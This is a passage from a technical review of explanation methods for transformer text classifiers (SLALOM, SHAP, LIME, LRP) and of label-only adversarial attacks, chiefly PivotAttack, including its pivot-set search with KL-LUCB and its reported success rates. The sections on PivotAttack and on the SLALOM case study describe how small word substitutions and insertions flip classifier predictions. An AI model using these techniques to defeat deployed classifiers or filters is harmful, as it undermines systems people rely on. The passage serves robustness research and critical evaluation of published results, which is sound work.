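The weights a₁ to aₙ come from a softmax, so they are positive and sum to 1. The output is therefore a weighted average of the value vectors. The proof applies this to a text that repeats one token k times, such as "perfect perfect perfect":

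1. All copies have the same embedding, so they have the same value vector v and the same attention score before the softmax.
2. The softmax gives each copy a weight of 1/k.
3. The attention output is k · (1/k) · v = v for every k.
4. The rest of the network receives only this output and the embedding of the token at which it reads the label, which is also the same for every k. The log odds are therefore the same for one copy and for a hundred.

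An additive model gives b + w for one copy, b + 2w for two and b + 3w for three. These outputs are equal only if w is zero.

The argument also covers larger networks. If a layer has several attention heads, each one computes the same kind of average. All copies leave the first layer with identical representations, so every later layer also receives identical tokens. In GPT-style models, a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, but an average over fewer copies of v is still v. The theorem also rules out additive models in which a token's weight depends on its position. The only exceptions are models whose output is constant or depends on the first token alone.

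Changing the output scale does not help, because an output that is constant in log odds is also constant as a probability. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about whole texts in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*. A transformer layer without position information gives the same output for a sequence and for that sequence written twice, because duplicating every token does not change an average. In an additive model, the second copy would double the sum of the weights.

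### What the proof leaves out

Real transformers receive information about word order, which the proof omits. BERT and GPT-2 add a different vector to the embedding at each position, so two copies of "perfect" have different value vectors and step 1 of the proof fails.

Leemann and colleagues argue that this makes little difference in practice. To compute a sum, the feed-forward layer after attention would have to undo the softmax for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and texts of up to 1,024 tokens, there are more than 10^4,500 possible texts. They cite a bound showing that a layer of BERT's size can match only tens of millions of arbitrary input-output pairs.

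This argument would also rule out SLALOM, which has to give the right output for all of those texts, yet the same paper proves that a transformer can represent SLALOM exactly. The bound applies to arbitrary outputs, which a network has to memorise one by one, whereas a sum follows a rule.

Yehudai and colleagues show how position information can make counting possible. Suppose a text contains ten copies of a token and the last one carries a mark. Attention gives each copy a weight of 1/10, so the mark reaches the feed-forward layer at a tenth of its strength. The layer then takes the reciprocal and gets the count, 10. If the token's additive weight is 1.5, multiplying the count by 1.5 would give the additive output. The feed-forward layer's width has to grow in proportion to the length of the text, so the method is possible but impractical for long texts.

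Addition also seems hard for transformers to learn. When Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers to count tokens in sequences of length 50, the errors grew sharply on longer sequences. This supports a weaker version of the claim by Leemann and colleagues, namely that transformers with position information rarely learn to add, although some could.

The proof still works for rotary position encodings, which many newer language models use, because these encodings affect the attention weights but leave the value vectors unchanged. If all the value vectors are equal, any weights that sum to 1 give the same average.

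In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for texts that begin with a few fixed tokens and then repeat one token n times. As n grows, the representation of the last token approaches that of a single copy on its own. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove that repeating the last token once more has less and less effect as a text gets longer, provided that position information fades with distance. When they asked Gemini 1.5 to add up long rows of ones, it often answered 100 once the row had about a hundred or more.

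A fixed beginning matters for classifiers too, because BERT puts a special token, CLS, before the text and reads the label from it. Leemann and colleagues treat CLS as an ordinary token in their theory, but CLS followed by copies of "perfect" is not a text of identical tokens. If CLS and each copy receive equal attention, the copies together receive 1/2 of the attention when there is one copy, 2/3 when there are two and 10/11 when there are ten. The output can therefore change with each new copy, but by smaller amounts. According to *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024), a start token fixed severe counting failures in transformers with rotary position encodings or no position encodings, but helped less on inputs outside the training range.

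The theorem also concerns all texts at once, while LIME describes only shortened versions of one text. If no word occurs twice in a review, no deletion leaves a text of repeated tokens, so the theorem does not apply. If "great" occurs twice, deletions can leave just one copy or just both, and a transformer without position information gives the same output for each. An additive model that matched the transformer on every deletion would have to give each "great" a weight of zero, however strongly the word affects the prediction. But LIME only approximates the transformer, and the theorem sets no minimum for the error.

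### The test with repeated "perfect"

To find out what trained models do, Leemann and colleagues built a dataset in which the true log odds are the sum of the word weights. Each text is a random sequence of about 15 words from a vocabulary of ten. "Perfect" has a weight of 1.5, "best" 1.0, "good" 0.6, "ok" -0.6, "bad" -1.0 and "worst" -1.5. The other four words have weight zero. A program adds up the weights in each text, converts the sum to a probability and uses it to draw a positive or negative label.

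Leemann and colleagues trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on these labels, all with their usual position embeddings, and compared them with simple fully connected networks. They then tested the models on texts that repeat only the word "perfect" a growing number of times. The true log odds rise by 1.5 with each copy. The fully connected networks followed this rise with some error, but the transformers' output stayed almost constant, however many layers they had.

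The test texts are very unlike the training texts. Only one word in 20 was "perfect" during training, so a random ten-word text would contain nothing else about once in 10^13 draws. The result shows that these transformers did not learn the rule well enough to extend it to such texts, but they may still be nearly additive on ordinary ones.

### A value and an importance for each token

SLALOM stands for "softmax-linked additive log odds model". It gives each token t a value v(t) and an importance s(t), and predicts

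log odds = α₁v(t₁) + α₂v(t₂) + … + αₙv(tₙ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / (exp(s(t₁)) + … + exp(s(tₙ)))

A token's value is the log odds it would produce alone. Its importance determines how much that value counts when other tokens are present. Adding the same number to every importance does not change the model's output, so Leemann and colleagues fix the sum of the importances. With more than two classes, a token has one importance and a separate value for each class.

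Suppose "great" has a value of 2 and an importance of 2, and "the" has a value of 0.5 and an importance of 0. In "great the", the weights are e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88 for "great" and 0.12 for "the".

| Text | Calculation | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| great | 1 × 2 | 2.00 |
| the | 1 × 0.5 | 0.50 |
| great the | 0.88 × 2 + 0.12 × 0.5 | 1.82 |
| great great | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 | 2.00 |

Deleting "the" from "great the" raises the log odds from 1.82 to 2, so the leave-one-out score of "the" is −0.18 even though its value is positive. In "great great", deleting either copy leaves the log odds at 2, so both copies score 0.

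Both results follow from a general formula for leave-one-out scores in SLALOM, where F is the log odds of the whole text:

score of token i = αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ) × (v(tᵢ) − F)

Deleting a token lowers the log odds only if its value is above F. In an enthusiastic review, mild praise has a negative score because it pulls the average down. If most of the weight is on words with values close to 2.5, F is also close to 2.5, and each of these words has a small score. The problem with "superb" and "brilliant" therefore occurs in SLALOM for any text with several strong words of similar value.

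SLALOM can match behaviour that no additive model can. Leemann and colleagues queried a four-layer BERT with texts of one or two words. They fitted an additive model with a separate weight for each position to the first four texts in the table. They fitted SLALOM only to the texts "perfect" and "worst", giving the two words equal importance.

| Text | BERT | Additive model | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|
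| perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.6 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 | −2.6 | −0.05 |

The additive model has to give "perfect" a weight of zero in second position, so it misses the word's effect after "worst". The paper's value for the last row, 2.6, is the sum for the opposite word order.

SLALOM cannot represent every interaction, because its output always lies between the lowest and highest token values in the text. It cannot reproduce the earlier "not good" example. If its values and importances match the three shorter texts, its output for "The film is not good" lies between −1 and 3, while the classifier's log odds are −3. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM scores single tokens and does not cover the meaning of phrases.

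### Recovering the two scores from queries

If a classifier follows SLALOM exactly, a searcher with score-based access can find all the scores for n different tokens in 2n − 1 queries. Querying each token alone gives its value. Pairing each with a reference token gives the importances. For "great", "the" and "great the", the queries return 2, 0.5 and 1.82. The weight of "great" is then

(1.82 − 0.5) / (2 − 0.5) = 0.88

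and its importance exceeds that of "the" by log(0.88 / 0.12) = 2. The paper's formula for this step has the wrong sign, but this does not affect the argument. The reference token must have a different value, since otherwise the denominator is zero.

The procedure is numerically unstable on real models, so Leemann and colleagues fit SLALOM to many queries instead. Their fast version, SLALOM-eff, queries random pairs of words from the review. Their high-fidelity version, SLALOM-fidel, removes up to five random tokens from the whole review, then alternates between optimizing the values and the importances, holding the other set fixed each time.

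In one comparison, both versions of SLALOM and LIME made 5,000 queries for each explanation. SLALOM-eff took 2.0 seconds and LIME took 3.9, because two-word texts are quick to process, but SLALOM-eff did not reduce the number of queries. Fewer queries may be enough, since 500 gave SLALOM a score of 0.924 on a test that deletes the top-ranked tokens, compared with 0.914 for SHAP. Two-word texts are very unlike the reviews the classifier was trained on, so SLALOM-eff relies heavily on the model's behaviour on unnatural inputs.

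### Shapley values and SHAP

A Shapley value also gives each token a single score, but it averages the token's effect over many contexts. Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1951 as a way to divide a group's gains fairly among its members. If we add a text's tokens one at a time to an empty text, each token changes the model's output by some amount. The token's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders of adding the tokens.

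Take "great the" again and assume that the empty text has log odds of 0.

| Order | Change from "great" | Change from "the" |
|---|---|---|
| "great" first | 2.00 | −0.18 |
| "the" first | 1.32 | 0.50 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.66 | 0.16 |

The two Shapley values add up to 1.82, the output for the whole text. The tokens' separate effects are 2 and 0.5, and their interaction is 1.82 − 2 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.68. Each Shapley value is the token's separate effect plus half of the interaction. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) proves more generally that Shapley values are linear combinations of the separate effects and interactions that make up the function. Someone who sees only the final scores cannot tell how much of each comes from an interaction.

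*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) proposed Shapley values as a standard for explanations that give each feature one score, and called them SHAP values. Removing tokens from a text of n tokens can leave 2ⁿ different subsets, so practical methods use a sample of them. Sarpong and Commey explain that Kernel SHAP's regression coefficients equal the Shapley values if the regression weights the masked texts in a particular way and does not penalize the coefficients. LIME's usual weights do not produce Shapley values, so the two methods can score the same token differently.

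SHAP returns the exact weights of an additive model, but only if the model has learned them. On texts that repeat "perfect", Leemann and colleagues found that SHAP values for BERT and GPT-2 were too high for short texts and too low for long ones. A constant output would produce this pattern. If the log odds are 2.5 for one or more copies and 0 for an empty text, SHAP assigns 2.5 to a single copy and 0.25 to each of ten copies, compared with the true weight of 1.5.

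### Fidelity on synthetic texts and reviews

Leemann and colleagues also drew 10,000 ordinary texts from the ten-word dataset and fitted surrogate models to the transformers' outputs. The table shows the mean squared error in log odds.

| Target model | Linear model | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 1 layer | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| DistilBERT, 1 layer | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| DistilBERT, 12 layers | 0.51 | 0.28 |
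| GPT-2, 1 layer | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 0.26 | 0.20 |

SLALOM did better than the linear model in every case, but only slightly for GPT-2. The linear model's typical error was about 0.5 to 0.7, while the true log odds in this dataset have a standard deviation of about 2.4. If the transformers' outputs vary by a similar amount, a linear model still captures most of the variation on ordinary texts, despite failing badly on repeated words.

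An additive model with separate weights for each position did worse than the linear model throughout. The additive model includes the linear model as a special case, so the cause is probably the fitting procedure, which penalised large weights.

Transformers almost perfectly learned a second dataset, whose labels follow SLALOM. Leemann and colleagues take this as evidence that SLALOM suits transformers better than a sum does. But they used 400,000 training texts for this dataset and about 25,000 training examples for the additive one, so the extra training may explain part of the difference.

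Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from real reviews and used each explanation to predict the change in log odds. SLALOM-fidel had up to 70% less squared error than the next-best method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network and needs access to its weights. LIME, Kernel SHAP and LRP had similar errors, which the researchers suggest may be close to the best a linear explanation can do.

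That conclusion is uncertain because the methods learn from different inputs. SLALOM-fidel trains on removals of up to five tokens, which closely resemble the test, while LIME is also fitted to much larger removals. Comparing SLALOM-fidel with a linear model fitted to the same small removals would separate the effect of the softmax from that of the sampling.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) also identifies the softmax as one reason LRP scores disagree with leave-one-out scores, because LRP approximates it by a linear function. Another reason is that AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Skipping the softmax and passing scores back only through the value vectors brought LRP closer to the leave-one-out scores.

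Leemann and colleagues used the AttnLRP version of LRP as a baseline, so a better form of LRP might narrow SLALOM's lead. The 2025 experiments covered only BERT, a toy example and a simple network with linear attention.

### Good rankings from poor predictions

SLALOM's advantage largely disappears when the task is to rank tokens. In the insertion test, Leemann and colleagues start from an empty text and add a review's tokens from highest score to lowest. The test measures how far the prediction falls short as tokens are added, so lower is better. The table shows the results on IMDB reviews. The paper's caption mislabels the test as a deletion test.

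| Method | BERT | DistilBERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLALOM-fidel | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.050 |
| LIME | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.230 |
| SHAP | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| LRP | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.069 |

On BERT, the differences between SLALOM, LIME and SHAP are about as large as the standard errors. LIME's additive form cannot be the reason it failed on GPT-2, since SHAP is also additive and scored best there. The GPT-2 classifier was also weak, with 74% accuracy.

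SLALOM-fidel did worse than SLALOM-eff and SHAP on Yelp reviews in a test that deletes tokens from the top of the ranking. Averaged over the three models, the scores were 0.69 for SLALOM-fidel, 0.80 for SLALOM-eff and 0.85 for SHAP, where higher is better. SLALOM-fidel was built for accurate predictions after a few deletions, and it did not give the best order for deleting many tokens.

A method can rank tokens well and still predict outputs badly because a ranking uses only the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the predictions wrong. Interactions can have a similar effect. For example, the text "great great the" has log odds of 1.90 with the same values and importances as before. The leave-one-out scores are 0.08 for each "great" and −0.10 for "the", and the Shapley values are 0.91 and 0.08. The next table uses each set of scores as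 an additive model, subtracting the scores of the deleted words from 1.90.

| Deleted words | Actual log odds | Predicted from leave-one-out scores | Predicted from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.83 |
| one "great" | 1.82 | 1.82 | 0.99 |
| both copies of "great" | 0.50 | 1.74 | 0.08 |

Both sets of scores rank "great" above "the", which is the right order for an attacker who wants to lower the log odds. The leave-one-out scores predict single deletions exactly but miss most of the drop when both copies of "great" are deleted. The Shapley values greatly overstate the effect of deleting one copy, because they divide the pair's combined effect equally between the two copies.

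An attacker who tests each edit on the target model needs only a good ranking, but predicting how many deletions will flip the label also requires fidelity. If this text needed to fall below log odds of 1, the Shapley values would suggest that one deletion is enough, while the leave-one-out scores would suggest that even two are not.

Good ranking results are also weak evidence that a surrogate model has the right form. Leemann and colleagues applied SLALOM-eff to a fully connected network that classifies reviews by word frequencies and has no attention. SLALOM ranked tokens better than LIME and SHAP on this network too, with a deletion score of 0.960, against 0.948 for LIME and 0.802 for SHAP.

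The SLALOM study ranks tokens by v · exp(s), which is proportional to αv, the amount a token contributes to the sum. It presents this score as a simplification of the gradient α(v − F), but dropping F can change the sign. For "the" in "great the", the gradient is −0.16 but the simplified score is positive. A search for words whose deletion lowers the log odds should keep F in the formula, since a word with a positive value can weaken a very positive review.

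### What the separate scores add

Two scores, a value and an importance, can separate words that matter on their own from words that matter mainly in combination with other words. Leemann and colleagues compared both scores with word weights from a Naive Bayes model, which are based on how often each word appears in positive and negative reviews. The average rank correlation with these weights was 0.64 for the values and 0.34 for the importances.

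The evidence that importances match human judgement better than values do is weaker. On Yelp reviews in which people had marked the relevant words, importances ranked a marked word above an unmarked one 72.4% of the time, compared with 71.6% for values.

In a case study, Leemann and colleagues used SLALOM scores to find weaknesses in a BERT classifier trained on IMDB. They scored about 1,200 tokens from 15 reviews and kept those with an importance above 2. Some of these tokens had strongly negative values even though they are not plainly negative words, including "somehow", "maybe", "probably", "however" and "surprised". Four small edits, such as adding some of these words, changed the prediction for one positive review to negative while leaving its content essentially the same.

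This attack adds words, while leave-one-out scores measure only the words already in a text. In SLALOM, adding a word moves the log odds towards the word's value score, and moves them further if its importance score is high, so the two scores can help in choosing which words to insert. A single review changed by hand does not show how often such insertions work, and Leemann and colleagues did not compare them with an ordinary attack.

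## Searching for sets of words: PivotAttack

LimeAttack and the attacks that delete words one at a time score each word separately. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses label-only access to search for a small group of words whose presence keeps the predicted class stable, then replaces words in that group. Liang and colleagues argue that this finds combinations of words that separate scores miss.

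Like LimeAttack, PivotAttack starts from the original text, not from a heavily altered one as HQA-Attack does.

### Retention precision

Take a text x and a set S of its words. The searcher keeps every word in S, replaces each other word with the unknown-word placeholder at a fixed probability, and queries the target model. The retention precision of S is the probability that the label stays the same:

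p(S) = P( f(z) = f(x) ), where z is a randomly masked version of x that keeps all of S

The whole text always has a retention precision of 1, and larger sets generally score higher, as *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) points out for sets of this kind. A useful explanation therefore has to be small. Liang and colleagues define the pivot set as the smallest set S whose retention precision p(S) reaches a threshold τ, which they set to 0.85. Because the search can only estimate p(S) from samples, they require p(S) ≥ τ to hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

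Before the search, the attack masks random words in five copies of the text, with no words protected from masking. If the label stays the same in too many copies, the attack skips the text.

### Growing the set one word at a time

Testing every set of words would take far too many queries, so the search is greedy:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Form one candidate set for each remaining word by adding that word to the current set.
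3. Estimate the retention precision of each candidate and keep the best one.
4. Stop when the set reaches the threshold or the search has used its share of the queries. Otherwise return to step 2.

Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a line from a film review, "shaping one great character interaction throughline". In the first round, "great" has the highest retention precision of the six words, but it falls short of 0.85. The second round pairs "great" with each of the other five words, and the pair "great" and "character" reaches 0.85.

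A made-up classifier shows how such numbers can arise. It starts from log odds of −4.5 for "positive" and adds 3 for "great", 2 for "character", 1 each for "shaping" and "throughline", and nothing for the other two words, so the full line has log odds of 2.5. The search masks each unprotected word with probability 1/2.

| Word | Weight | Retention precision alone | Retention precision with "great" |
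|---|---|---|---|
| great | 3 | 0.63 | – |
| character | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| shaping | 1 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| throughline | 1 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| one | 0 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| interaction | 0 | 0.31 | 0.63 |

With only "great" protected, the log odds start at −1.5. The label stays positive if "character" survives the masking, which has probability 1/2, or if "character" is masked but "shaping" and "throughline" both survive, which has probability 1/8. Protecting "character" as well raises the starting log odds to 0.5, so no masking of the other words can change the label.

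A greedy search cannot go back on a word it has added, but a beam search would take more queries.

### KL-LUCB

The table lists exact probabilities, but a searcher sees only labels and has to estimate each probability by repeated queries. Querying every candidate equally often wastes most of the queries on words such as "one". Dividing the queries well is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate set is a machine, called an arm, and each query is a pull with a reward of 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes. The searcher wants to find the best arm in few pulls.

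PivotAttack uses an algorithm for this task called KL-LUCB, which comes from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. It keeps a confidence interval for each candidate. If N queries have given an observed share p of unchanged labels, the interval contains every value q for which

N · d(p, q) < β, where d(p, q) = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

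The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly a true probability of q would explain an observed share of p. The number β grows slowly with the number of candidates and rounds. If β is 3, a candidate that kept its label in 4 of 5 queries has an interval from 0.27 to almost 1, and one that kept its label in 40 of 50 queries has an interval from 0.64 to 0.91.

The algorithm then works as follows:

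1. Query each candidate a few times.
2. Find the leader, which has the highest estimate, and its strongest rival, which has the highest upper limit among the others.
3. Query one more masked text for each of the two and update their intervals.
4. Stop when the rival's upper limit is no more than ε above the leader's lower limit. Otherwise return to step 2.

Weak candidates get few queries after the first step, because their upper limits soon fall below those of the best candidates. The algorithm guarantees that the retention precision of the chosen set is within ε of the best candidate's with probability at least 1 − δ.

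### The origin in Anchors

PivotAttack takes its search from *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), an explanation method by the inventors of LIME. An anchor is a rule that is enough to fix the prediction, so that changes to the rest of the input almost never matter. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the pair "not" and "bad". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin objected that LIME gave "not" a positive weight in one sentence and a negative weight in another, and a reader could not tell which would apply to a new sentence. An anchor, by contrast, applies only when all its words are present. An earlier paper, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), searched for the shortest such rule by sampling, with a simpler kind of confidence interval.

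The original method selects anchors with high coverage, meaning they apply to many other texts. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) report in *A Sea of Words* that the standard program instead looks for the shortest anchor. By default, the program also has a 1/2 chance of replacing each unprotected word with a placeholder, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues describe replacing words with similar ones. PivotAttack is close to the program's version but uses much looser settings.

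| Setting | Anchors | PivotAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Required retention precision (τ) | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Tolerance (ε) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Permitted chance of error (δ) | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Search | Beam of 10 sets | Greedy |

With the printed settings, KL-LUCB gives PivotAttack almost no guarantee. The chosen set's retention precision is only guaranteed to be within 0.9 of the best, with a probability of at least 15%, and sampling can stop as soon as the leading set's lower confidence limit reaches 0.1. Liang and colleagues may have printed confidence levels instead of error levels, since 0.9 and 0.85 would be ordinary confidence levels, but stricter settings would need many more queries.

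PivotAttack's search gets 80 queries, which is few compared with the sampling behind an ordinary anchor. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) report in *MAnchors* that one explanation can take several hours in some settings, mostly because of the sampling. Reusing earlier explanations let them cut the number of samples for Llama 3 by 87%.

### Results with 100 queries

In the main experiments, PivotAttack uses up to 80 of the 100 queries per text to search for the pivot set. It uses the rest to test replacements for the pivot words, taken from each word's 50 nearest neighbours in a word embedding space. If the search uses all 80, the remaining 20 are too few to test every neighbour of even one word. The attack gives priority to the altered text most similar to the original, and it moves on to words outside the pivot set if queries remain.

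The table shows attack success rates against BERT. HyGloadAttack starts from a heavily altered text, and VIWHard uses a separate model to pick important words.

| Dataset | Average words | PivotAttack | LimeAttack | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 133 | 9.7% | 7.2% | 9.7% (HyGloadAttack) |
| Yahoo | 151 | 39.7% | 36.6% | 39.0% (VIWHard) |
| Amazon reviews | 79 | 15.5% | 13.4% | 16.3% (HyGloadAttack) |
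| Film-review sentences (MR) | 18 | 47.5% | 40.1% | 41.3% (HyGloadAttack) |
| SNLI | 20 | 25.8% | 25.3% | 25.5% (HyGloadAttack) |

PivotAttack clearly leads on MR, ties with HyGloadAttack on Yelp, and loses to it on Amazon. On Yelp it changes 1.0% of the words, compared with 2.1% for HyGloadAttack and 2.6% for LimeAttack, so its edits are harder to notice.

Across the eight target models and five sentiment and topic datasets, PivotAttack had the highest success rate in 35 of 40 cases, tied in three and lost in two. One loss came on Amazon reviews with Qwen2.5, which classified texts from a prompt without further training. PivotAttack succeeded on 21.8% of those reviews, LimeAttack on 23.7% and TextHacker on 22.8%. In 16 of the 35 wins, PivotAttack led the best rival by less than one percentage point, a gap that chance alone could produce with 1,000 texts per dataset.

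The highest success rates are the least informative. PivotAttack flipped 93.5% of Qwen2.5's correct answers on Yahoo, but the model had put only 23.7% of the questions in the correct one of ten topics. Predictions that weak are easy to change, and every competing method also succeeded on more than 82% of them. After the same model was fine-tuned on Yelp reviews, almost every attack failed, with PivotAttack flipping 3.9% of its correct answers and the best competing methods 3.7%.

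All these figures come from Liang and colleagues' own tests. The experiments in *LBA* include four earlier label-only attacks but not PivotAttack. Results for the same attack also vary between papers. LimeAttack's success rate against BERT on MR is 40.1% in Liang and colleagues' tests and 29.2% in its own paper, so the classifiers or the rules must have differed.

### Removing parts of the attack

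Liang and colleagues removed parts of PivotAttack one at a time and attacked an LSTM with 100 queries.

| Version | Success on Yelp | Success on MR |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 16.8% | 50.6% |
| Random words as the pivot set | 13.7% | 46.0% |
| Fixed limit on edits | 14.4% | 47.2% |
| Random order for words outside the pivot set | 16.6% | 50.2% |

Choosing the pivot set at random lowers the success rate by 3.1 points on Yelp and 4.6 on MR, so the search does find useful words. But the random version still achieves more than four fifths of the successes on both datasets. Loosening the limit on edits when many queries remain helps almost as much as choosing the words by search.

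A second test with 300 queries removed parts of the search itself. Without the bandit's repeated sampling, success fell from 15.2% to 13.6% on Yelp and from 49.8% to 46.3% on MR. Without the screening step, which gives up on stable texts, it fell to 13.8% and 47.9%. Liang and colleagues explain that the screening avoids wasted queries, but that would not account for the gain if every text has its own 300 queries, because giving up on one text cannot help to flip another. The screening would raise the success rate if the calculation left out the discarded texts or if all the texts shared one budget.

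### The study with ten participants

To test whether pivot sets make sense to people, Liang and colleagues asked ten computer science students to compare PivotAttack with LimeAttack, without showing the methods' names. For each method, the students looked at ten sentences with the two words it rated most important. They then answered 20 questions by picking, from five words, the two that the method would choose. Finally, they said which method's choices were more reasonable.

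Students predicted PivotAttack's words slightly better and generally found them more reasonable. In a sentence that begins "it's hard to resist his enthusiasm", PivotAttack chose "hard" and "resist", while LimeAttack chose "it" and a later word, "even".

The prediction test is easy to pass by chance, because an answer counted as correct if it included at least one of the two right words. Someone who picks two of five words at random misses both with probability 3/10, and so scores 70% on average. The LimeAttack example is also odd, since that attack is supposed to leave out stop words such as "it".

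The students also predicted the algorithm's choices rather than the classifier's predictions. *Anchors* used the stricter test, in which 26 participants saw explanations of a model and then predicted its answers for new inputs, with the option of saying "I don't know". After one anchor, 93% to 100% of the answers they gave were right, depending on the task. After one LIME explanation, 58% to 98% were right, although participants with LIME answered more often. None of the four tasks was text classification, so the result does not carry over directly to pivot sets. Words that seem reasonable to students may not be the ones the classifier uses, as the input-reduction experiments by Feng and colleagues showed.

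### Sufficient sets and necessary sets

Keeping a pivot set is approximately sufficient to preserve the label, whatever happens to the other words. An attacker needs a set whose replacement changes the label, such as the minimal flip set. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) uses "necessary reason" for a minimal set that is guaranteed to change the decision when altered in the right way.

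*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) states that replacing a set of words can flip the prediction exactly when the words outside the set are not sufficient. This partly supports PivotAttack. Every flip set must contain at least one word from every sufficient set, because replacing only words outside a sufficient set leaves it intact, and the label cannot change. An attacker who knows a sufficient set of two words therefore knows that any successful edit must change at least one of them.

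But changing a word in one sufficient set may not change the prediction, because a text can have several such sets. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example in which "Tastes" and "good" suffice for a prediction, and so do "Tastes" and "refreshing". Many methods return only one of these sets.

Two made-up classifiers show the consequences for an attack. The first labels a text positive only if it contains both "not" and "bad", and the second if it contains "superb", "brilliant" or both. The search masks each unprotected word with probability 1/2.

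| The label is positive if the text contains | Nothing protected | One word protected | Both protected | Pivot set | Edits needed to flip the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Both words | One |
| "superb" or "brilliant" | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Either word | Two |

In the second case, the search returns only "superb", with perfect retention precision. Replacing it does not change the prediction, because "brilliant" still supports the label. The text with the larger pivot set needs fewer edits, so an attacker cannot use the size of a pivot set to determine how many words to change.

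PivotAttack can recover from this. "Brilliant" also scored 1.00 in the first round, so the attack tries it next after running out of pivot words, if queries remain. This helps only if the attack keeps its replacement for "superb" while it tests replacements for "brilliant". The order of the words outside the pivot set made almost no difference in the ablation, which suggests that the attack rarely succeeds this late.

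An attack based on sufficiency also has trouble with texts close to the decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a person whom a model assigns to the high-income class with a probability of only 0.57. Almost any change flips the prediction, so the anchor needs nine of the person's twelve recorded characteristics. An attacker would want to start with borderline cases because they are the easiest to flip, but in these cases the search for a sufficient set takes the most rounds and returns a set that covers most of the input.

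Whether a set of words is sufficient also depends on how the searcher masks the other words. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025), a network learned to mark the sufficient words in film reviews. When the mask token replaced the other words, short pieces such as "don't" and "off" were enough to keep the prediction for one review negative. When random words replaced them, the network marked longer phrases, such as "wandering off the TV" and "really hard", because the random words could push the prediction towards positive. PivotAttack finds its set with placeholders but then swaps in near-synonyms. A word can be essential to the label even if replacing it with any of its synonyms leaves the label unchanged, as with "excellent" in the deletion-based attacks.

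### How much of the gain comes from interactions

Liang and colleagues attribute PivotAttack's advantage over LimeAttack partly to its modelling of interactions between words. The first round of the search can't provide this, because it ranks words in the same order as an additive model would. Let k be the probability that an unprotected word survives the masking. The retention precision of the empty set is an average over the texts that keep a word w and those that lose it:

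p(nothing protected) = k · p(w present) + (1 − k) · p(w absent)

Rearranging gives

p(w present) − p(w absent) = (p(w present) − p(nothing protected)) / (1 − k)

The left side is the coefficient that w would get from an unweighted linear model fitted to the labels of very many such masked texts. On the right, only p(w present) differs between words, and it is the retention precision of the set {w}. Given enough queries, both methods therefore rank the words the same way. The linear model makes better use of each query, because one masked text provides evidence about every word in it, whereas PivotAttack, as described, samples separately for each candidate.

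Interactions can affect the search from the second round on, when it measures each new word together with those already in the set. But a set of two words is not evidence that the words interact. For example, the made-up classifier that needed both "great" and "character" is additive in log odds. Lopardo and colleagues prove a general version of this for an exhaustive form of Anchors. If the classifier is linear in word frequencies, the anchor consists of the words with the largest coefficients, after adjusting for how rare each word is. A multi-word anchor for such a model only shows that no single word was strong enough.

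On long texts, the search is unlikely to get far into a second round within the query limit. A 133-word Yelp review has 133 one-word candidates, too many to test once each with 80 queries. Even an 18-word sentence takes 90 queries in the first round if each candidate starts with five, the number Liang and colleagues give for their sampling procedure. The six-word example with "great" and "character" fits within the limit, with 30 queries for the first round and 25 for the second. The program may share masked texts between candidates to save queries, but the paper does not describe this.

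Yet Liang and colleagues regard interactions as crucial for long texts in particular, and report that PivotAttack's lead widens with length in a test on 100 texts per length range. In their main results, however, its lead over the best rival was smaller on longer texts. Averaged over the eight target models, it was 2.8 points on the two datasets of short sentences (MR and SST-2) and 0.4 points on the three datasets of longer texts.

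The attack also makes few edits, which limits how often they can interact. Against BERT, the perturbation rate was 5.9% on MR, or about one word in an 18-word sentence, and 1.0% on Yelp, or between one and two words in an average review. If replacing one word flips the label, the flip can't depend on an interaction between edits, though the set of words could still have helped the attack choose which one to replace.

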